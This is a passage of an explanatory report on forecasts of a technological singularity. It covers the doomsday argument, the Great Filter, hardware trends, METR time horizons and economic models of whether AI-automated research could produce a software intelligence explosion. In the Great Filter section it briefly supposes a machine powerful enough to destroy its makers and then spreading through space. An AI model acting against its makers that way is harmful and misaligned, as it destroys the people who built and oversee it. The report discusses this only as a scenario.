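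Twenty times 117 billion is 2.34 trillion, which leaves room for about 2.2 trillion more births, or 17,000 years at the present rate. The same rule gives an even chance that fewer than 117 billion births remain, or less than 900 years at that rate, and about an 8% chance that humanity ends by 2100.

If everyone who ever lives uses Gott's rule, the first 5% are wrong and the rest are right. The rule therefore already accounts for the natural objection that people in the distant past could have reasoned the same way and would have been wrong. The objection does show that the rule can fail badly for people who really are early, and they can't tell from the rule that they are.

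A more troubling problem is that the answer depends on whether you count births or years, and the rule gives no reason to prefer births. Gott also applied his rule to time. He took our species to be about 200,000 years old and was 95% confident that it would last at least another 5,100 years but no more than 7.8 million. Counting years puts the chance that humanity ends by 2100 at about 1 in 2,700, roughly 200 times smaller than the chance from counting births. The answers differ because a large share of all births has taken place recently.

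### Who counts as an observer?

Both versions assume that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group, such as all the people who will ever live. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption. Its best-known rival, the self-indication assumption, is that a possible world is more likely the more people it contains whom you could have been. Katja Grace's paper *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* explains both.

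This cancels the doomsday argument exactly. A world with 200 trillion people has 1,000 times as many people as a world with 200 billion, so your existence raises the odds of the larger world over the smaller one by a factor of 1,000. Your early place in the order of births lowers those odds by the same factor, so the chance of the smaller total goes back to 10%.

But the self-indication assumption has strange consequences of its own. Bostrom imagines a philosopher choosing between two theories of physics, one of which implies a trillion times as many people as the other. Under the assumption, the philosopher could declare the theory with more people almost certainly true and tell the physicists not to bother with an experiment. The Effective Altruism Forum post adds that an AI that accepted the assumption might take a baseless threat seriously if it involved enough people.

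The worry remains even if you're unsure which assumption is right. If you give each one a 50% chance, the probability of the smaller total is the average of 99% and 10%, or about 55%.

The self-sampling assumption requires deciding who belongs in the group. If Neanderthals and other early humans count, more people have already been born, so the predicted total rises. If only people who have thought about the doomsday argument count, the group began in the 1980s and could end because people lose interest.

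The choice of group matters most for machines and for people who turn themselves into machines. If they don't count, a singularity that turned everybody into machines would end the group without anyone dying unwillingly, and it would fit the doomsday argument as well as a fatal plague does. Counting them makes a singularity that produces trillions of new minds look unlikely under the argument, whether or not humanity survives long enough to see a singularity. I have found no principled rule for group membership that most philosophers accept, which is a good reason not to base a forecast on the argument.

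### The silent sky

Hanson, the economist who questioned Moravec's timetable, drew a different warning from astronomy. In a 1998 essay, he asked why no civilization has visibly spread across space, although the universe is billions of years old and has a huge number of planets where one could have begun. He concluded that at least one step between lifeless matter and a spreading civilization must be extremely improbable, and he called the combined obstacle of all the steps the Great Filter.

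Suppose a billion planets could have produced a spreading civilization near enough for us to notice, and none did. The chance that such a planet produces one is then probably not much more than one in a billion. Most of the difficulty could lie in our past, for example in the origin of life, in which case humanity has been lucky and has little left to overcome. It could also lie ahead, in which case almost no civilization that reaches our stage gets much further.

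A filter ahead would have to stop almost every civilization. A danger that destroyed half of them would hardly help to explain the silence, since it would take 30 such dangers in a row to reduce a billion civilizations to one. But the filter would not have to kill anyone, because a civilization that survived comfortably at home for a billion years would be as hard to see as an extinct one.

Grace argued that AI is a poor candidate for the filter. A machine powerful enough to destroy its makers could probably travel through space better than they could, and for most goals it would have a use for the extra matter and energy. Astronomers would see what the machine built instead of what its makers built. The silence is therefore no reason to fear such machines more, but it makes dangers that leave nothing behind to spread, such as a war or an engineered disease, more likely candidates.

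A friendly singularity ought to spread visibly too, so the silent sky suggests that few civilizations near enough to observe have had a singularity of either kind. Something may have destroyed them first, and this possibility is the most direct support the silence provides for the idea that extinction comes first. But there may also have been no such civilizations, superhuman AI may be too hard to build, or machines may have reasons not to spread.

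Grace's argument doesn't rule out every kind of AI as a cause of extinction. If terrorists used ordinary AI tools to design a fatal germ, they would leave no machine able to cross space. A machine that spread at nearly the speed of light would also be hard to spot, because its light would arrive only shortly before it did.

The self-indication assumption makes a filter ahead of us look more likely. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) compares possible worlds that have the filter in different places. With a million planets where life might begin, perhaps one reaches our stage if the filter comes early. If it comes late, all of them do, and nearly all then fail. The late-filter world has a million times as many people in our position, so the assumption makes it a million times as likely. Using the assumption to avoid Carter's argument therefore leads to another argument for doom.

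*Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) examined three principles of this kind, at most one of which can be correct. Two reliably implied that people have underestimated the risk of extinction. The third, the self-sampling assumption, usually did too, but gave different results for some values of the model's parameters.

### Perhaps nobody was ever there

Sandberg, Ord and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler replied to Hanson's puzzle in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They argued that the silence looks surprising only because people multiply single best guesses and forget how uncertain each guess is.

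Their simplest example has nine conditions that a star must meet to produce a civilization. If each has a probability of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. If scientists instead know only that each probability lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, the expected number is still 100. But the chance that the galaxy is empty rises to about 21%, because a few very low values can make the product tiny.

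The real uncertainty is far greater. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* reports their suggestion that estimates of how often life begins could be wrong by more than 200 orders of magnitude. When they combined ranges for all the conditions and accounted for the lack of any sign of other civilizations, they found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

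This greatly weakens the evidence for a filter ahead. Suppose that before looking at the sky, you think there is a 10% chance of such a filter, and a 40% chance of silence without one because nobody else exists. Seeing the silence raises your estimate of a filter from 10% to about 22%. If you had been so sure of other civilizations that you gave silence only a 0.1% chance without a filter ahead, seeing it would have raised your estimate to 99%. Hanson's puzzle is alarming only to people who are nearly that sure, and nobody knows enough about the origin of life to justify such confidence.

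The self-indication assumption would still favour a late filter, because it counts heavily against worlds in which people like us are rare. But it favours worlds with vast numbers of simulated people who have experiences like ours even more strongly. Anyone who accepts the assumption therefore has reason to suspect that we are in a simulation, where an empty sky would be poor evidence about what stops real civilizations.

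## How computing and AI have advanced since the predictions

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when computers would reach the power they thought a singularity would need, and some of those dates have now passed. Individual chips have improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected. The computing power that companies put into AI has grown much faster than chips have improved, mainly because companies have spent far more on it.

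### Why processors stopped speeding up

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses as it switches is roughly

$$P = CV^2f$$

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. *C* and *V* can each fall by a factor of 1.4, while *f* rises by the same factor. Each transistor then uses half as much power, so the chip has twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and runs no hotter.

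Engineers call this Dennard scaling. It ended in the mid-2000s. Transistors at very low voltage leak current even when switched off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. With *V* fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor using as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many transistors needs twice the power. Manufacturers couldn't get rid of that much heat, so they mostly stopped raising clock speeds. Intel's first Pentium ran at 60 million cycles a second in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 billion. At the earlier pace, they would have reached about 7,000 billion.

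The popular 18-month version of Moore's law lost its basis at the same time. The Intel executive David House had arrived at 18 months by combining Moore's two-year doubling of transistor counts with the increasing speed of each transistor.

Transistors kept shrinking after 2005, though more slowly, and chip designers say the industry has been behind Moore's law since about 2010. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began producing its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025. It said transistor density was about 15% higher than in the previous generation, while Moore's law would have required it to double in about two years.

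Joining chips together hides some of the slowdown. Nvidia's A100 processor had 54 billion transistors in 2020, and its Blackwell processor had 208 billion in 2024, close to the fourfold increase Moore's law predicts over four years. But Blackwell is two chips side by side. Each has about 104 billion transistors in roughly the same area as the A100, so density doubled in four years instead of two.

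Each generation of chips also costs more to make. The tools for making advanced chips double in price about every four years. In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Moore's law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said it was alive. Each view suited the speaker's company, since Nvidia sells clever chip designs and Intel was trying to sell smaller transistors.

### What a dollar buys

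The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics processors, the chips that now run most AI, doubles roughly every two to two and a half years. On Kurzweil's 2001 curve, it would double about every 11 months by 2025. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, but it has grown.

Kurzweil's later figures imply a doubling every 16 months since 2005. But those years include a one-time gain from the move from ordinary processors to chips designed for AI. Chip designers have also sped up AI by using shorter, less precise numbers, going from 32 binary digits to 16, then 8, and sometimes 4, which leaves only two more possible halvings.

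He also expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2020. He put a personal computer at a little over 10⁹ in 2005 and the gain since then at about 11,200 times, which makes roughly 10¹³, a thousandth of the target. A $999 graphics card that Nvidia launched in January 2025 can do about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations per second, or up to 9 × 10¹⁴ very imprecise ones. The target is still between 10 and 200 times higher.

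Moravec thought 10¹⁴ would be enough and expected it in the 2020s, so judged by the same card, his prediction was almost exactly on schedule. Both men extended much the same trend, but Moravec did better because he used a lower estimate of the brain's computing power and, in his later work, assumed slower progress.

### Where AI's computing power came from

AI companies trained their models without waiting for cheap machines. According to Epoch, the computing used to train the leading AI models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would have taken Moravec's $1,000 machine more than 6,000 years.

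A company pays once to train a model and can then run copies of it for millions of customers, so it makes sense to spend enormous sums on training. Moravec overlooked the economics of copying when he saw no reason to use a supercomputer to imitate one person while real people were so plentiful.

Three quantities determine the size of a training run:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{speed of each chip} \times \text{length of the run}$$

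Suppose a company uses twice as many chips each year, each chip is 40% faster, and each training run lasts 50% longer. Training compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 4.2 a year. These are round numbers, but Epoch's analysis also found that using more chips contributed the most to growth, with longer runs and faster chips adding to it. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so only the gain in chip speed belongs to the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil described. Even that gain overstates the trend, because faster chips usually cost more.

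Neither spending on training runs nor their length can grow this fast for long. If the price of a $1 billion run doubled every year, it would exceed $100 billion after seven years and the world's annual economic output after 17. A run much longer than a year is usually a mistake, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. If runs now lasted three months and became 50% longer each year, they would reach a year in about three and a half years.

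Electricity and memory are more immediate problems. The largest AI data centres now draw nearly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory beside them, and the few companies that make this memory can't build factories as fast as orders grow.

### Better algorithms

Researchers have also learned to get the same results from less computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that they have already used up: removing duplicated text from the web pages used for training, and finding a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

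The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how large such gains can be. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on the same hardware in the least time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. Training became 33 times faster in about two years, or between five and six times faster each year. Large models may not see the same speedup, since the volunteers were tuning everything for one small task.

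For AI as a whole, estimates of the yearly improvement in computing efficiency range from about 3 times to about 60 times. Tadepalli found that sources disagree more about this rate than about anything else in a model of AI research. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower ones usually measure how much less computing it takes to predict text equally well. The highest measure how much less computing a newer model needs to match an older one on tests of ability, so they also count better training data and whatever small models learn by imitating large ones.

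The sources of progress are easier to compare when all are expressed as doublings. In the table, training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year.

| Source of growth | Doublings a year |
|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | about 0.45 |
| More spending, including longer runs | about 1.7 |
| Better algorithms, at 3 times a year | about 1.6 |
| Better algorithms, at 60 times a year | about 5.9 |

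Cheaper computing accounts for about 12% of the total with the lowest estimate for algorithms, and less than 6% with the highest. It therefore explains very little of the recent pace, although no company could have afforded to start without decades of falling chip prices.

### What AI can do with it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares them with people by the length of task they can manage. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits an S-shaped curve,

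$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *k* is 0.9, the model completes about 78% of 15-minute tasks and 22% of four-hour tasks. To complete 80% of tasks, it would have to stick to those of about 13 minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) gives METR's results up to February 2026. The last row comes from a November update, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes, based on a report in The Information.

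| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Faisal puts the horizon's latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This matches the table, where the horizon grows from 40 minutes to 40 hours in 21 months, or about six doublings. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year.

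Even people who work on these measurements underestimated the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled forecasting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. The November result of about a working week, or 40 hours, was near the top of Cotra's original range.

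The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. It rates the ability of AI models and the difficulty of tests on the same scale, so a model's result on a test depends on how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so the ranking depends on how much weight each kind of test gets.

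Epoch reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is at most a modest acceleration across the industry. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores at Anthropic had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

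### How far to trust the time horizons

METR has warned people not to take its recent figures too literally. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for the model, and it was running out of them. Cotra adds that METR had often estimated how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it. Ord notes that the longest tasks were only 16 hours, and METR said it couldn't use its tasks to measure longer horizons.

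The November update added much longer tasks, so a figure of about a week is now within the measurable range. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the times recorded for humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they would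 be for a typical expert.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor may not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the recent growth, which took place above 30 minutes.

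A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself had listed. In METR's tasks, a computer can score all the work, no other AI systems or people get in the way, resources are rarely short, and few mistakes do lasting harm. He also complains that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

METR has begun to test work that requires judgement. It asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and works best when a computer can check the answer.

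In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons (the length of tasks that AI can complete) extrapolated from Epoch's index with data from inside AI companies. Naam concludes that the extrapolations greatly overstate the horizon for real research tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

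OpenAI's own data support part of this criticism. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeed at its research work:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That horizon is doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but it is still far short of a working week. The 80% horizon barely rises, from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because there are only two points for each month, and the staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the agents improved. Still, it suggests that AI is improving quickly at real work but is much less reliable at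 it than METR's tests imply.

Ord raises a different problem with extrapolating the time horizon. An AI system that became perfectly reliable at tasks of this kind would have an infinite time horizon, yet it might still be unable to learn new skills quickly or have original ideas. The chart would show a mathematical singularity merely because the failure rate had reached zero.

### Linear or exponential?

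Thorstad's best evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power was the finding by Thompson and colleagues that gains in chess and four other fields had been roughly linear. If each doubling of computing power *C* adds a fixed amount *b* to performance, then

$$\text{performance} = a + b\log_2 C$$

When *C* doubles every year, performance rises by *b* every year, so an exponential input gives a straight line.

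In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson and colleagues attribute at least half of the improvement in all five fields to computing power. Each extra unit made only a tiny difference, but since 1990 the amount in use had grown by between 38% and 145% a year, depending on the field, which multiplies it by between 25 and 7,800 over ten years. Falling prices accounted for part of the growth. Progress of this kind therefore slows as soon as the exponential growth in computing does.

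Ord objects to calling the gains in chess linear. A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, the measure that gives the odds of winning, so the same gains are linear in rating points and exponential in strength. He doubts that either description is the correct one.

Strength and computing power can still grow at different speeds. On the rating scale, 120 extra points double the odds of winning. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, the odds grow only as the square root of computing power, so doubling them takes four times as much computing. Thorstad could reasonably say that this is still a small gain for so much computing. But there is no natural reason to measure intelligence by the odds of winning, and if it were measured by the square of those odds, chess programs would improve in proportion to their computing power.

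Epoch's index has the same ambiguity, because equal gains in points multiply the odds of success by equal factors. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a scale on which an extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as an extra degree does on a thermometer. Without such a scale, nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling.

Some questions have the same answer whether progress is measured directly or by its logarithm. One is Ord's question of whether a model predicts a literal singularity, since taking a logarithm can't turn infinite growth into finite growth. Another is what AI systems do, such as whether they finish a week's programming or design a useful experiment. Thorstad's straight lines and Kurzweil's curves don't show this.

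### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moravec: $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s | About right |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020 | Still short in 2025 by a factor of 10 to 200 |
| Kurzweil: three-dimensional circuits replace flat ones by 2019 | Right for storage chips, mostly wrong for processors |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes a Turing test by 2029 | Passed in a short form |
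| Vinge: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided |
| Modis: transistor counts grow at most about eightfold after 2012 | Wrong |
| Allen: growing complexity slows the understanding of human thought | Right about the brain, but AI didn't need it |

Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test has done better than his forecasts about hardware. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen held five-minute tests in which judges talked with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the test requires two-hour interviews, so he hasn't won it yet, but his predicted date of 2029 no longer looks rash.

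Kurzweil expected researchers to develop the software largely by scanning and copying the brain, and to run it on machines that cost about $1,000. Instead, they trained huge neural networks on text, in data centres that cost billions. He got the date right but the method wrong, so he deserves only part of the credit, and his success is weak evidence for his later date of 2045 for the singularity.

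Allen made nearly the opposite mistake by assuming there was no way around a real difficulty in one field. He and Greaves were right that understanding the brain would take a long time, but wrong to think this would hold AI back. Modis made the same mistake about chips. He correctly expected progress to slow, but he set the limit far too low. Blackwell has about 20 times as many transistors as the maximum on his chart.

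Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. With four years left before 2030, AI systems already surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but METR's tests of judgement suggest they don't yet surpass people generally.

### Did the trend hold?

Growth in computation per dollar slowed, so Kurzweil was wrong about that trend. But the computing power used for AI grew faster than he or Moravec imagined, and AI's abilities grew with it. Critics who expected AI progress to slow as chip improvements slowed have so far been wrong.

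Growth that depends on spending is less secure than growth from cheaper chips, because budgets can stop rising in a single year. If spending levelled off while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate of total progress, in doublings per year, would fall to slightly more than half its present level. If algorithms were improving sixtyfold a year, it would fall only to about four-fifths. Both estimates hold only if researchers can keep finding better algorithms without running larger and larger experiments.

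## Whether research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up

Good's argument works only if machines get better at finding improvements in AI at least as fast as those improvements get harder to find. Thorstad relies on economists' measurements of how quickly research gets harder for people. But an AI workforce, unlike a human one, could grow each time it makes a discovery.

### How fast research gets harder

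*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers used to raise an output by 5% a year and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. Doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers when the paper was written as in the early 1970s. The paper reports the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the sales of individual firms.

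For the American economy as a whole, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing business and government investment in intellectual property by a typical researcher's wage. As a stand-in for that wage, they used the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. By this count, research effort grew by 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, or almost thirtyfold. Total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, grew by only 1.41% a year, or about two and a half times.

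### Jones's equation

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had published a model of this process in 1995. Most estimates for AI use some version of it:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, so the left side is its growth rate. *I* is the research effort at that moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The two exponents do most of the work:

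- λ (lambda) allows for duplication. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Teams often chase the same idea, which makes λ smaller. When it is 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, a doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. When it is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep up exponential growth forever.

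The returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β. If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows *r* times as fast, so the simplest estimate of *r* is the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. For the American economy, that is 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply about 0.32.

The same calculation gives a surprisingly high *r*, about 5, for chips, the field that supplies the most quoted evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is slightly more than four doublings. Density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades or so, so each doubling of research effort brought roughly five doublings of density.

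### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software, measured by how much research the systems can do on a given computer. If *A* doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to *A*, so *I* = *cA* for some constant *c*, and Jones's equation becomes

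$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The dividing line is λ = β, which is the same as *r* = 1. (This is the equation *dA*/*dt* = *kA*ᵖ from the start of the report, with *p* = 1 + λ − β, so growth with *r* above 1 is singular.)

Using AI labour also settles how to measure *A*, because the only relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much research the machines can do. For chips, *r* depends on the measure used. It would be half as large if progress were measured by transistor width instead of density, because halving the width quadruples the density.

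The table compares *r* = 0.7 with *r* = 1.2, assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Workforce and research are shown as multiples of their starting values.

| Doubling | AI workforce at the start | Research needed (*r* = 0.7) | Months taken | Research needed (*r* = 1.2) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
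| 2nd | 2 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 10.7 |
| 3rd | 4 | 7.2 | 21.7 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 4th | 8 | 19.5 | 29.3 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| 5th | 16 | 52.5 | 39.4 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| 10th | 512 | 7,400 | 174 | 181 | 4.2 |

In both cases, each doubling needs more research than the last. With *r* = 0.7, the research needed grows 2.7-fold each time, faster than the workforce, so the waits get longer and ten doublings take 53 years. With *r* = 1.2, it grows only 1.8-fold, so the waits get shorter and ten doublings take a little over six years. The equation would then reach infinity after about nine years.

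If *r* is only slightly above 1, the acceleration is hardly an "explosion". With *r* = 1.2, the time per doubling halves only after six doublings, a 64-fold gain in efficiency. With *r* = 1.07, that takes about 15 doublings, a 40,000-fold gain, and the software might reach some limit before then. With *r* = 3, it takes one and a half doublings. Duplication slows the acceleration further. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still 1.2, the tenth doubling takes about seven months instead of four.

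### Why harder ideas don't rule out an explosion

Bloom and colleagues showed that progress has needed more and more researchers, which means β is greater than zero. They report that ideas are getting harder to find in every field, but an AI that does its own research can still speed up as long as β is smaller than λ.

The fields studied showed no such acceleration because the number of human researchers depends on population, education and budgets, and better transistors don't create more chip designers. With *r* at about 5, chip research would have accelerated enormously if the number of researchers had grown in proportion to transistor density.

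Something like this may have happened with people. Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that for most of history better technology allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas. The model predicts that growth would speed up for as long as technology limited the population. The link between technology and population broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. This fits the population figures that Christiano gave Felten, but historians know too little about the economies of the distant past to test the model closely.

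A value of *r* below 1 wouldn't rule out a very large burst of progress either. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson (2025), argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. The research workforce would jump before any feedback took effect.

Suppose that the workforce jumps a hundredfold and *r* is 0.7. The pace of progress leaps and then declines, but it takes a long time to fall back to where it was. If the workforce jumps by a factor of *N*, then by the time the old pace returns, efficiency has grown by a factor of

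$$N^{\,r/(1-r)}$$

which here is 100 to the power of 2.33, or about 46,000. If efficiency had been doubling every year before the jump and there is no duplication, about 15 years' worth of progress would take slightly more than three. With *r* = 0.3, the gain would be only about sevenfold. So the choice between "explosion" and "no explosion" at *r* = 1 is too sharp. A value of 0.9 would feel much more like 1.1 than like 0.3 to anyone living through it. (All of these sums leave out the time needed for experiments and training, which could matter a great deal.)

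### Estimates for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated *r* in several kinds of software. Their best data was for Stockfish, a free, frequently updated chess program. Stockfish's rating rises both when the program improves and when it runs on a faster computer, so they could convert software gains into equivalent hardware gains. Doubling the computer's speed adds about 99 rating points, so they counted a gain of that size from better software as a doubling of software efficiency.

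They had only a few data points for the other fields, so they started with a wide range of possible values and used the data to narrow it. The resulting ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Software | Returns to research (*r*) |
|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 (best estimate) |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
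| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that is the field least like training a neural network. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1. Even that estimate depends partly on how the statistics treat a single event, the sudden jump in Stockfish's efficiency in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

Other researchers have turned these wide ranges into single numbers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes the finding to be an *r* of about 1.25 for software. It allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the parameter for how fast ideas get harder to find, enough to put *r* well below or well above 1.

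Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software progress, in machine learning and in computer science more widely, with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put *r* above 1. They think a software intelligence explosion could follow, in which the first fully automated systems produce dramatically better ones within months.

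These results support each other less than they seem to. *GATE* took its figure from Erdil and colleagues. In its later report on how fast and large an explosion might be, Forethought says that both the report and Eth and Davidson drew heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. An error in those estimates could therefore appear in all of these results.

### An estimate from 2026

Jones's equation treats research effort as a quantity, which oddly implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could do the research of a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

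Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do eventually hold research back. If only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires returns to research above 1 for both kinds of progress.

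| | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli then ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs, and efficiency was weaker than capability in 80%. The capability estimate comes partly from METR's time horizons, so it shares their problems. But it has more room for error, because returns to capability could be a third of the best estimate and still pass.

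The 49% is best read as a sign of how little is known, because the result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, which is disputed. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning everything else in the model would remove only 24%.

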